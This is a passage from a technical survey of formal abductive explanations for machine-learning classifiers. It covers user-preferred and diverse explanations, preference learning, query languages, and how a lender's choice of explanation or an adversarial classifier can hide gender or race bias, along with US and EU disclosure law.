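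Everyone would need the same amount of training in how to read their format, including the rule about adding up FFAs. They would then say whether changing certain features could alter the decision, whether a given feature played any part in it, and which changes might reverse it. The possible answers should include "I can't tell from the explanation", which would sometimes be correct. This would identify people who see {credit} and conclude that the bank balance was irrelevant. Finally, they would answer questions about new cases without seeing the explanations, to test what they had learned about the classifier.

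A study comparing two formats would need larger groups than Shitole and colleagues used, which had 20 or so people each. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, individual accuracy with correct explanations had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a study needs about 90 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two formats.

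There would be a strong case for the smallest AXp if its readers answered more of the questions correctly than readers of FFA, without wrongly dismissing the features it leaves out. If they did dismiss those features, but people shown two AXps did not, a second explanation would be a better choice than a score. There would be a strong case for FFA if its readers could use the scores to predict which changes are safe, and not just to name the feature with the longest bar.

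## Can the choice follow the user's wishes, or a few explanations stand for all?

A smallest explanation is the same for every reader. But someone refused a loan for being over fifty can't change their age, and a patient may not recognise the name of a blood test. When a decision has many AXps, a slightly longer one may suit the reader better.

### Stating a preference in advance

*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to tell a program which explanations a person wants. For random forests, the explanations are majoritary reasons, which guarantee the votes of more than half the trees. For a single decision tree, majoritary reasons are the same as AXps.

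| Preference | What the user supplies | Finding the best majoritary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed features | a list of features | polynomial |
| Constraint | a logical formula that the explanation must satisfy | polynomial if the formula is easy to test |
| Layers | groups of features, ranked by how welcome they are | polynomial |
| Weights | a cost for each feature | NP-hard |

Given a list of allowed features, the algorithm removes all the others at once and tests whether the allowed ones still guarantee the decision. If they do, it continues with ordinary deletion. The approved loan applicant, whose AXps are {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}, might rule out credit and the bank balance and get {age, purpose}. Ruling out age as well leaves no explanation, because purpose alone doesn't guarantee approval.

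An empty answer is still useful to the applicant. By hitting set duality, every AXp uses at least one excluded feature exactly when the excluded features contain a CXp. So changing only credit, the bank balance and age could lead to a refusal.

Audemard and colleagues use the same reasoning to look for bias. If every explanation of a college admission mentions that the applicant comes from a rich town, the decision was biased. But if the explanations are majoritary reasons for a forest's decision, this test can find bias where there is none. Suppose one tree accepts applicants from rich towns, another accepts applicants from everywhere else, and a third accepts everyone. The forest accepts everyone, so the town is irrelevant. Yet the only majoritary reason for accepting an applicant from a rich town is the town, because without it only the third tree is certain to accept.

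A constraint can express a legal rule about what explanations must contain, but requiring a particular feature can make an explanation misleading. If the approved applicant's explanation must mention age, deletion may end with {age, bank}, even though the bank balance alone is enough for approval.

Layers set the order in which the algorithm tries to delete features. It starts with the least welcome, so these remain only if the decision can't be guaranteed without them. This always produces an explanation, but it can be long. In the earlier classifier $a \vee (b_1 \wedge \dots \wedge b_{99})$, a reader who finds $a$ slightly less welcome than the other features gets all 99 of those instead of $a$ alone.

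Weights allow a compromise. If $a$ has weight 50 and each of the others has weight 1, {a} has a lower total weight than the 99 features together. As in the earlier proposal to favour familiar features, a solver minimises the total weight. If the solver runs out of time, the program removes any unnecessary features from the best set found so far.

The software library PyXAI offers all of these options except general constraints. According to PyXAI's *Preferences* page, users can enter their own weights or have the program derive them, for example from how common the words in a feature's name are. They can also exclude features, and if no explanation remains, the program returns an empty list. A user who doesn't know about CXps would probably take the empty list for a failure.

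Users can also express a preference through examples. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* describes explanations that must cover reference cases as well. An applicant could name a friend who has the same credit score but little in the bank and wants a car. Only {credit} applies to both. The extra condition raises the difficulty to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which includes $\Sigma_2^p$, although the paper reports that its algorithm is quite efficient in practice.

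### How far preferences narrow the field

Audemard and colleagues tested weights on forests trained on 22 data sets, with up to 250 decisions each and a limit of 60 seconds per decision. They had no real users, so they tried equal weights, which give the smallest explanations, and three substitutes for a user's wishes. These favoured features with high SHAP scores, features that were important to the forest as a whole, or features with common names. The average numbers of explanations tied for best on five of the data sets were:

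| Data set | Equal weights (smallest) | SHAP | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Divorce | 41.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Heart disease | 41.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Student mathematics | 44.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Liver patients | 54.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The averages include only decisions for which the program listed every tied explanation in time, so those in the first column are probably too low. On a data set about sick horses, the program finished in time for 6 of the 250 decisions with equal weights and for 50 with SHAP weights.

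Weights clearly break ties, but almost any uneven weights would. In *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, Bounia, Goliot and Chafik (2023) included random weights in a similar experiment and found far fewer preferred explanations than AXps whichever weights they used. A short list therefore doesn't show that its explanations are better for anyone.

Both papers also make a mistake when preparing the weights. The solver requires positive numbers, so they add the same amount to every weight. This can change which explanations are best, because a longer explanation gains the extra amount more times, although Audemard and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose the weights for the approved loan are −3 for credit, −1 for the bank balance, and −2 each for age and purpose, and the lowest total is best. The best explanation is {age, purpose}, with a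 total of −4. After adding 4 to each weight, the best is {credit}, with a total of 1, while {age, purpose} has a total of 4. So the experiments tested the stated preferences mixed with an unstated preference for short explanations.

### When preferences conflict

Bounia and colleagues give an example with three bankers. A decision tree refuses an applicant who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35,000 and hasn't repaid an earlier loan. The decision has three AXps, each made up of the unpaid loan and two of the other three features.

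The first banker prefers not to mention age, because the applicant can't change it. This banker values the contract at 5, age at 1, income at 8 and the unpaid loan at 4, and wants the explanation with the highest total, which is {contract, income, unpaid loan} at 17. The second banker values the unpaid loan at 10 and everything else at 1. All three AXps then tie at 12, because each contains the unpaid loan and two other features. The third banker wants age included, and two of the AXps include it. The first and third bankers therefore have no preferred explanation in common.

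The result of adding up the bankers' weights depends on the scale each banker uses. Suppose the third banker gives age and the unpaid loan a weight of 10 and every other feature a weight of 1. When these are added to the first banker's weights, {age, income, unpaid loan} has the highest total, 34. If the first banker had tripled every weight, which expresses the same preferences, {contract, income, unpaid loan} would have the highest total, with 63 against 60.

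Choosing the explanation with the highest total also favours long explanations. For the approved loan, if credit and the bank balance are worth 3 each and age and purpose 2 each, {age, purpose} has the highest total, 4, although it consists of the two less valued features. This doesn't affect the bankers, whose explanations all have the same length.

### Learning the preference from choices

Few people could say what weight a feature should have, but many could pick the clearer of two explanations. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) learn the weights from such choices in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*. Their program explains puzzles such as Sudoku one step at a time. Each step is a minimal set of filled cells and rules that forces the number in another cell, so it resembles an AXp.

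In one example, two steps can each prove that a cell contains a 6. One uses four filled cells and three rules, and the other uses eight filled cells and one rule. The researchers consider the second easier to understand, although it is larger. It presumably works because the other eight numbers are already in the same row, column or block.

The program describes each step by a list of counts $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$, such as the number of column rules or of filled cells with the same number as the new one. The cost of a step is $\sum_i w_i \phi_i$, and the program looks for the cheapest. When the user chooses between two steps, it updates the weights:

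$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(\phi(\text{rejected}) - \phi(\text{chosen})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ controls how much each answer changes the weights. Suppose the program counts only cells and rules, both with a weight of 1, so that the two steps cost 7 and 9. If the user chooses the larger step and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight of cells falls to 0.6 and the weight of rules rises to 1.2. Both steps now cost 6. If the user chooses the larger step again, its cost falls to 3 and the smaller step's cost falls to 5.

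In this example, the weight of cells changed more just because steps use more cells than rules. The researchers correct for this by dividing each count by the larger of the two values in the pair.

The program also has to decide which pairs to show. An established method, the Choice Perceptron, shows the step that is best under the current weights and another that is good but different. The second step is often no better on any count, so the user's answer is obvious and teaches the program nothing. The new method, MACHOP, only shows a second step that is better on at least one count. It also favours differences on some counts over others, using the weights

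$$u_i = q_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log |Q|}{N_i}}.$$

$|Q|$ is the number of pairs shown so far, and $N_i$ is how many of them differed on count $i$. The first term, $q_i$, is the share of those $N_i$ pairs in which the user chose the step with the lower count. This term is high for counts that seem to matter to the user, and the second term is high for counts the program has rarely tested.

The researchers first tried this on simulated users with known weights who gave a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. They scored each explanation step by the user's true weights, and a lower score was better. After 100 questions, the Sudoku steps that MACHOP chose scored 40 per cent higher on average than the best ones, and those the Choice Perceptron chose scored 200 per cent higher. On puzzles about who owns what or lives where, the figures were 90 per cent for MACHOP and 380 per cent for the Choice Perceptron.

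Thirty people then took part in a Sudoku experiment. After answering some questions, they compared steps chosen with their learned weights against the smallest steps:

| Questions answered | Chose the smallest step | Chose MACHOP's step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.2% | 25.2% |
| 30 | 10.8% | 70.7% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 72.6% |

The remaining answers expressed no preference. These results are good evidence that size isn't the main thing people want from an explanation, at least in Sudoku. But after ten questions the smallest step was more popular, so a poorly learned preference can be worse than none. The experiment also didn't test whether people understood the explanations they liked. Part of the preference may have been for easier cells, since the program could choose which cell to fill next as well as how to explain it.

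People waited an average of 1.4 to 3 seconds for each new pair from MACHOP. With simulated users, the wait was 36 to 49 seconds, partly because some of them favoured complicated steps. Fixing the order of the cells in advance cut that wait to about 8 to 13 seconds, but the results were slightly worse.

A loan applicant won't answer 30 questions before finding out why the lender refused. The lender could learn the weights from volunteers instead, but every applicant would then get an explanation suited to the volunteers. The method also assumes that a user's preferences stay the same from one case to the next and that the weights of the features in an explanation can be added up. The second assumption fails for someone who finds the credit score helpful only together with the bank balance.

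### A few explanations that differ

Another option is to show several explanations that have little in common. The only information this requires about the user is how many explanations they are willing to read.

Bounia and colleagues measure the distance between two explanations by counting the features that appear in only one of them. For the approved loan, {credit} and {bank} are 2 apart, and each is 3 from {age, purpose}. The most diverse pair is therefore {age, purpose} with either of the others. This measure favours long explanations: no two of the three AXps share a feature, but it still puts the longer one further from the others. With just three AXps and four features, the lender can avoid the problem by showing all of them: "Any one of these was enough: your credit score, your bank balance, or your age together with the purpose of the loan."

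For longer lists, Bounia and colleagues use the distance to compare the preferred explanations under different weights, not to select a varied set. They found average distances of 0.16 to 0.5 on the Compas data and 0 to 0.23 on data about student placements, and concluded that explanations of decision trees tend to be close together. However, they define the distance between two lists as that of the closest pair, with one explanation from each list, so it is 0 whenever the lists share an explanation. Two different AXps of a decision are always at least 2 apart, because neither contains the other. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the lists shared an explanation for at least three-quarters of the decisions, but we can infer little from it about how much the other AXps differ.

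A program can use weights to select a varied set of explanations without listing every AXp. After finding one explanation, it can raise the weights of the features in it and search again for the explanation with the lowest total weight. For the approved loan, if every feature starts with a weight of 1 and rises to 10 once it has been shown, the program might find {credit}, then {bank}, then {age, purpose}. Each search is a weighted MaxSAT problem, so it is as hard as finding a preferred explanation. The search for regions of a photograph, in the section on what people learn, was similar but chose from a list it had already found.

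Finding the most diverse pair is harder. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that combine assumptions with general knowledge to account for an observation. It proves that deciding whether there are two explanations that differ by a given amount is NP-hard, even if the knowledge consists only of statements of the form "if x, then y".

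Even a very diverse selection can give the wrong impression. In the earlier example with 20 pairs of features, the two most different AXps are the one with every $a_i$ and the one with every $b_i$. Together they mention all 40 features. A reader might conclude that there are two separate routes to the decision, when there are over a million.

### Letting the reader ask

Users could also ask their own questions. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) propose a query language for this, called ExplAIner. As with a database language, the user describes the result and the program works out how to find it.

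The language applies to models with yes/no features and two classes. Its basic objects are partial instances, in which some features have values and others are blank. The expression $y \subseteq x$ means that $x$ has the same value as $y$ wherever $y$ isn't blank. $\mathrm{AllPos}(y)$ means that every way of filling in the blanks gives a positive decision, and $\mathrm{AllNeg}(y)$ is the same for negative decisions. For a complete instance $x$, one can define a set that guarantees the decision as

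$$W(x,y) = (y \subseteq x) \wedge \big[(\mathrm{AllPos}(x) \wedge \mathrm{AllPos}(y)) \vee (\mathrm{AllNeg}(x) \wedge \mathrm{AllNeg}(y))\big].$$

The user asks for an AXp by adding that no $z$ with a strict subset of $y$'s values also works. The user asks for a smallest AXp by writing $\forall z\,(z \prec y \rightarrow \neg W(x,z))$, where $z \prec y$ means that $z$ has fewer values filled in than $y$, whichever they are.

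An earlier language, FOIL, couldn't compare numbers of features and couldn't express this. The proof uses a classifier that outputs "yes" if the first $n$ features are all true or the last $p$ are all true. When every feature is true, there are two AXps, one with $n$ features and one with $p$. For any FOIL formula, some $n$ is so large that the formula can't distinguish $p = n$ from $p = n + 1$. But the AXp with $p$ features is a smallest explanation only when $p = n$.

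Users can also ask how changes to the features would affect a decision. If we treat the loan's four conditions as yes/no features, at least three must change for the loan to be refused, and at most three can change with the loan still approved. Whether three changes lead to a refusal therefore depends on which three are made. Users can also ask whether a feature is necessary or relevant, combine conditions, or define their own order of preference.

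The number of SAT solver calls needed to check a query depends on the query, not on the size of the model. Finding a best explanation under a user's own order takes a polynomial number of calls. Both results require a fast test of whether a partial instance guarantees a decision. Decision trees and certain logical circuits have such a test, but random forests and neural networks don't unless P = NP.

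Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, built a program that answers queries in an earlier version of the language within seconds, on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. For trees trained on handwritten digits, it showed that adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed the decision, while inverting every pixel of an 8 did not. The program doesn't cover the whole language, because one part of the method takes polynomial time in theory but is far too slow in practice.

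Most loan applicants can't write logical formulas, so a lender would have to offer ready-made questions. Applicants also learn only what they ask about.

### Narrowing the list with facets

Facets can suggest which questions to ask. Schmidt and colleagues define a facet as something that occurs in at least one minimal explanation but not in all. In their example, a sailor finds that nobody has turned up for the usual Wednesday race. The possible explanations are that it is Wednesday and calm, or Wednesday and stormy. Wednesday is in both, so the facets are calm and storm.

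For AXps, a facet is a feature whose FFA is strictly between 0 and 1. A reader who includes or excludes a facet always rules out some explanations and leaves at least one. In the example with 20 pairs, all 40 features are facets at first. Choosing $a_1$ halves the number of explanations, makes $a_1$ necessary and rules out $b_1$. After 20 choices, only one explanation is left.

Scores can help decide which facet to offer first. The rejected maze path has eight AXps, and step 11 is in five of them, so asking about step 11 leaves either five explanations or three. Asking about step 13 leaves one or seven. Asking about a feature with an FFA close to 0.5 splits the list almost evenly. This use of FFA works even if the most frequent feature isn't the most important.

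Finding facets is usually much easier than counting explanations. To test whether a feature is necessary, the program fixes all the others and checks whether the decision can still change. Testing whether it is relevant can be harder, but not for a decision tree, where the program can read all the CXps off the paths to other classes.

Excluding a feature is also easier than including one. To exclude a feature, the program removes it before starting ordinary deletion, but to include one, it must find an AXp that needs it. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 1990 result that, in a restricted kind of logic, finding some explanation is easy but finding one that contains a given statement is NP-hard. A tool for a large model might therefore let users exclude features but not require them.

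The choices also determine which explanations the reader never sees. Someone who asks for an explanation of the maze that includes step 13 gets {13} straight away, without seeing the other seven.

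## What can the chooser of an explanation hide?

Usually the lender, not the applicant, decides which explanation the applicant sees, and the lender may have something to hide.

### A true explanation that conceals discrimination

Suppose a lender approves a loan if

(income is high) or (the applicant is a man and has no debts).

The lender refuses a woman who has a low income and some debts. The refusal has two AXps, {income, debts} and {income, gender}. Both have two features, so they tie for smallest. The lender sends her the first: "We refused your application because of your income and your debts."

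That is true, since this lender refuses everyone with a low income and debts, including men. But if she pays off her debts and reapplies, the lender will refuse her again, although it would approve a man with the same income and no debts. The second refusal has only one AXp, {income, gender}, so every correct explanation of it must include her gender.

The lender can easily conceal gender the first time by testing it before the other features, because ordinary deletion drops the first feature it tests unless every AXp contains that feature. An option to exclude unwelcome features can help a reader, but the lender could use it just as well to hide gender.

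Contrastive explanations can also hide the role of gender. The CXps are {income} and {gender, debts}, so if she sees just the smallest, she learns only that a higher income could have changed the result. FFA does reveal gender's role, giving gender and debts a score of 0.5 each and income a score of 1.

Even a formal test for bias can miss this refusal. In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) use Adnan Darwiche's definition, under which a decision is biased if every AXp contains the protected attribute. They trained a neural network on a survey of 1,257 people in the technology industry to predict who had sought mental health treatment. By this definition, 393 of the predictions were biased by gender.

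Gender is in every AXp exactly when {gender} is a CXp, so the test is whether changing only the person's gender could have changed the result. It couldn't have for the woman's first application, because a man with her income and debts would also have been refused. The test for a whole model is stricter, because a model fails if even one of its decisions is biased, as the decision on her second application was.

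The other 864 predictions in the survey each have at least one AXp without gender. Anyone who wanted to hide gender could therefore give all 864 people a correct explanation that doesn't mention it. There would be something to hide only where a prediction also has an AXp with gender, and Sonna and colleagues don't report how many of the 864 do.

### Classifiers built to hide race and gender

Biradar and colleagues tested whether influence scores could expose a classifier designed to deceive. They used a method that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020. It exploits a weakness of LIME and SHAP, which test a model on altered inputs that often look unlike any real person.

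The deceptive classifier has a detector that predicts whether an input is real or altered. If the input looks real, the classifier applies a biased rule based only on race or gender; otherwise, it applies a harmless rule based on something unrelated. Most real people therefore get a biased decision, while LIME and SHAP, which test the classifier largely on altered inputs, mostly detect the harmless rule.

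One experiment used the Compas data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, whom the classifier labelled as high or low risk. The biased rule used race. In the main version, the harmless rule's answer depended on whether two invented columns, unrelated to race, had different values. The other experiment used the German Credit data on 1,000 loan applicants. Its biased rule used gender, and its harmless rule used the loan rate as a percentage of income.

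The researchers listed all the AXps for each test case and ranked the features by each score, allowing ties. These are the percentages of the 618 people in the Compas test set for whom a feature came first or joint first:

| Attack | Score | Race | First invented column |
|---|---|---|---|
| On LIME | LIME | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| On LIME | FFA | 84.5 | 15.7 |
| On LIME | Weighted FFA | 84.5 | 15.7 |
| On LIME | Responsibility | 92.1 | 60.1 |
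| On SHAP | SHAP | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| On SHAP | FFA | 86.7 | 14.6 |
| On SHAP | Weighted FFA | 86.7 | 14.6 |
| On SHAP | Responsibility | 94.6 | 60.8 |

In the attack on LIME, LIME didn't rank race among the top three features for anyone. According to Biradar and colleagues, their own scores put race first for everyone except the people whose real data the detector had mistaken for altered data. The harmless rule decided those cases, so a lower rank for race was correct.

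The German Credit results are much less reliable. In the main run of the attack on LIME, all three scores put gender first for everyone, and LIME always put it second. But in repeats on ten random variations of the data, responsibility put gender first for only 60 per cent of people on average, and FFA for 53 per cent. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 and 39 points.

In the attack on SHAP, responsibility ranked gender first in an average of 25 per cent of cases and FFA in 18 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent or more in the main run. Both still did better than SHAP, which almost never ranked gender first, but someone who looked only at the top feature would usually have missed the bias. The detector may have made more mistakes on this smaller data set, so that gender decided fewer of the outcomes. On Compas, the repeated runs gave nearly the same results for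 FFA and responsibility as the main run.

### Would a smallest explanation have mentioned race?

In the attack on LIME, the percentages of people for whom race and the first invented column have the top responsibility score add up to 152.2, so the two features share the top score for at least 52 per cent of people. A feature with the top score occurs in a smallest AXp, but the published figures don't show whether these two occur in the same one. If they don't, whether the person is told about race depends on how the program breaks ties between smallest AXps.

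The classifier's design suggests that they usually do occur together. If the biased rule and the harmless rule give the same answer for a person, fixing race and both invented columns guarantees the decision, because it no longer matters which rule the detector selects. And if the detector classifies the person's data as real, an explanation without race will hardly ever be valid, since changing race changes the biased rule's answer.

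If the two rules agree for about half of the people, race should have the top responsibility score for about 92 per cent of people and each invented column for about 58 per cent, which is close to the reported figures. So a smallest explanation would probably have included race for most people in this experiment, however the program broke ties. But it would often have included the two invented columns too, so a reader couldn't have told that race alone had decided the case. FFA gives a better hint because it ranks race above them.

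The refused woman's case is different because her debts give the lender a second valid reason, separate from her gender. The lender can hide the gender reason by citing her debts, without needing a detector or a harmless rule.

### Scores leave room for choice too

A lender that has to publish scores can still choose the formula. For example, the second lender in Biradar and colleagues' paper could play down the 22-year-old's age by using FFA or responsibility. Both give age the same score as two other features, so the lender could list the three in whatever order suits it.

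The lender can also change the columns. Suppose the form that the refused woman fills in records the same debts in nine columns, and a man with a low income now needs all nine to be clear. Her refusal then has ten AXps, {income, gender} and nine that pair income with one of the debt columns. The scores for gender change as follows:

| Score for gender | One debt column | Nine debt columns |
|---|---|---|
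| FFA | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted FFA | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logic-based Shapley | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Gender has the same score as each debt column under every formula, so a letter that names the top four features could list income and three kinds of debt and leave out gender.

All four scores are positive for every relevant feature, so a complete list of exact scores can make gender look unimportant but, unlike a single AXp, can't leave it out.

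### The choices behind a short list of reasons

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that some discretion is unavoidable whenever an explanation highlights a few features and leaves out the rest. They discuss counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give for refusing credit. Their argument also applies to AXps, since an AXp names some relevant features and may omit others.

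One choice is what the explanation is for. Principal reasons are supposed to identify what counted against the applicant, while counterfactuals identify what would be easiest to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may conceal a decision's dependence on race or another fixed characteristic, and may even persuade people that they controlled the result. The refused woman who hears only about her income could be misled in this way.

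Another choice is how to compare changes measured in different units. One lender's data might make 5,000 dollars of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while another's might make it 10,000. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender by earning 7,000 dollars more or by staying in the same job another year. The first lender's program would recommend staying, and the second's would recommend earning more. Neither calculation accounts for which change is easier for this applicant.

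The lender also chooses the outcome the advice is meant to achieve. A counterfactual could describe how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate without mentioning that a different change would bring a lower rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most profit.

Omissions from an explanation can also do harm. An applicant told to raise their income may move to a better-paid job, not knowing that the lender also counts length of employment, and be refused again. To give better advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices.

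Offering several explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would let applicants use their own knowledge instead. But it could also reveal enough for somebody to reconstruct the model, so Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist. That worry seems at least as strong for AXps, since each one is an exact statement about the model's behaviour.

They propose that companies should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations. For a smallest AXp, the disclosure would need to include the rule for breaking ties. Otherwise, the refused woman still couldn't tell that the program had been set to avoid gender. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

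### What US lenders have to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, including by sex. Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

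The lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

The commentary doesn't require lenders that use a scoring system to select reasons by any particular method, but it describes two. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

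The two methods can rank the same factors differently. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment. If applicants who just passed scored an average of 40 and 25, the shortfalls are 20 and 15, and income comes first. If all applicants scored an average of 45 on both, the shortfalls are 25 and 35, and length of employment comes first. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either one's.

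Under these rules, the letter to the refused woman is accurate, because the lender did consider both her income and her debts. It may still break the rule against omissions, depending on whether her gender was a "principal reason" for the refusal. Barocas and colleagues note that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines that term well. If her gender was one, the lender had to disclose it, which would have meant admitting to illegal discrimination.

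The commentary is clearer about factors that lead to automatic refusal, such as a declared bankruptcy. The lender must disclose the specific factor. Each such factor is an AXp by itself. If an applicant has two, the rule seems to require the lender to disclose both, but a program that shows one smallest explanation would mention only one.

In a 2023 circular on complex models, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately reflect the real ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023). The bureau withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't change the regulation, which still requires specific reasons.

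A later change may make concealment matter more. In April 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. The bureau's summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the rules on reasons for refusal. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Applicants who suspect discrimination will probably now depend more on evidence that the lender treated them differently because of their gender or race, and a carefully chosen AXp can leave that evidence out.

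### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

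The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the person must also be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.

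A single AXp may well fail this last requirement. The refused woman can't learn from the explanation {income, debts} that the lender used her gender. A full list of FFA scores would show this, but it can also fail the requirement, because FFA gives a 0 to data that the procedure uses but that has no effect on the particular decision, such as the refused applicant's age in the first loan example.

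The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation, and it leaves the same room for choice. The lender could truthfully tell the woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, without mentioning {gender, debts}. The judgment doesn't specify how many reasons to give or how to choose among several valid ones.

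It does require a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This partly answers Barocas and colleagues' worry about revealing too much, since a regulator could examine all the AXps, including those that contain gender, without the company having to publish them.
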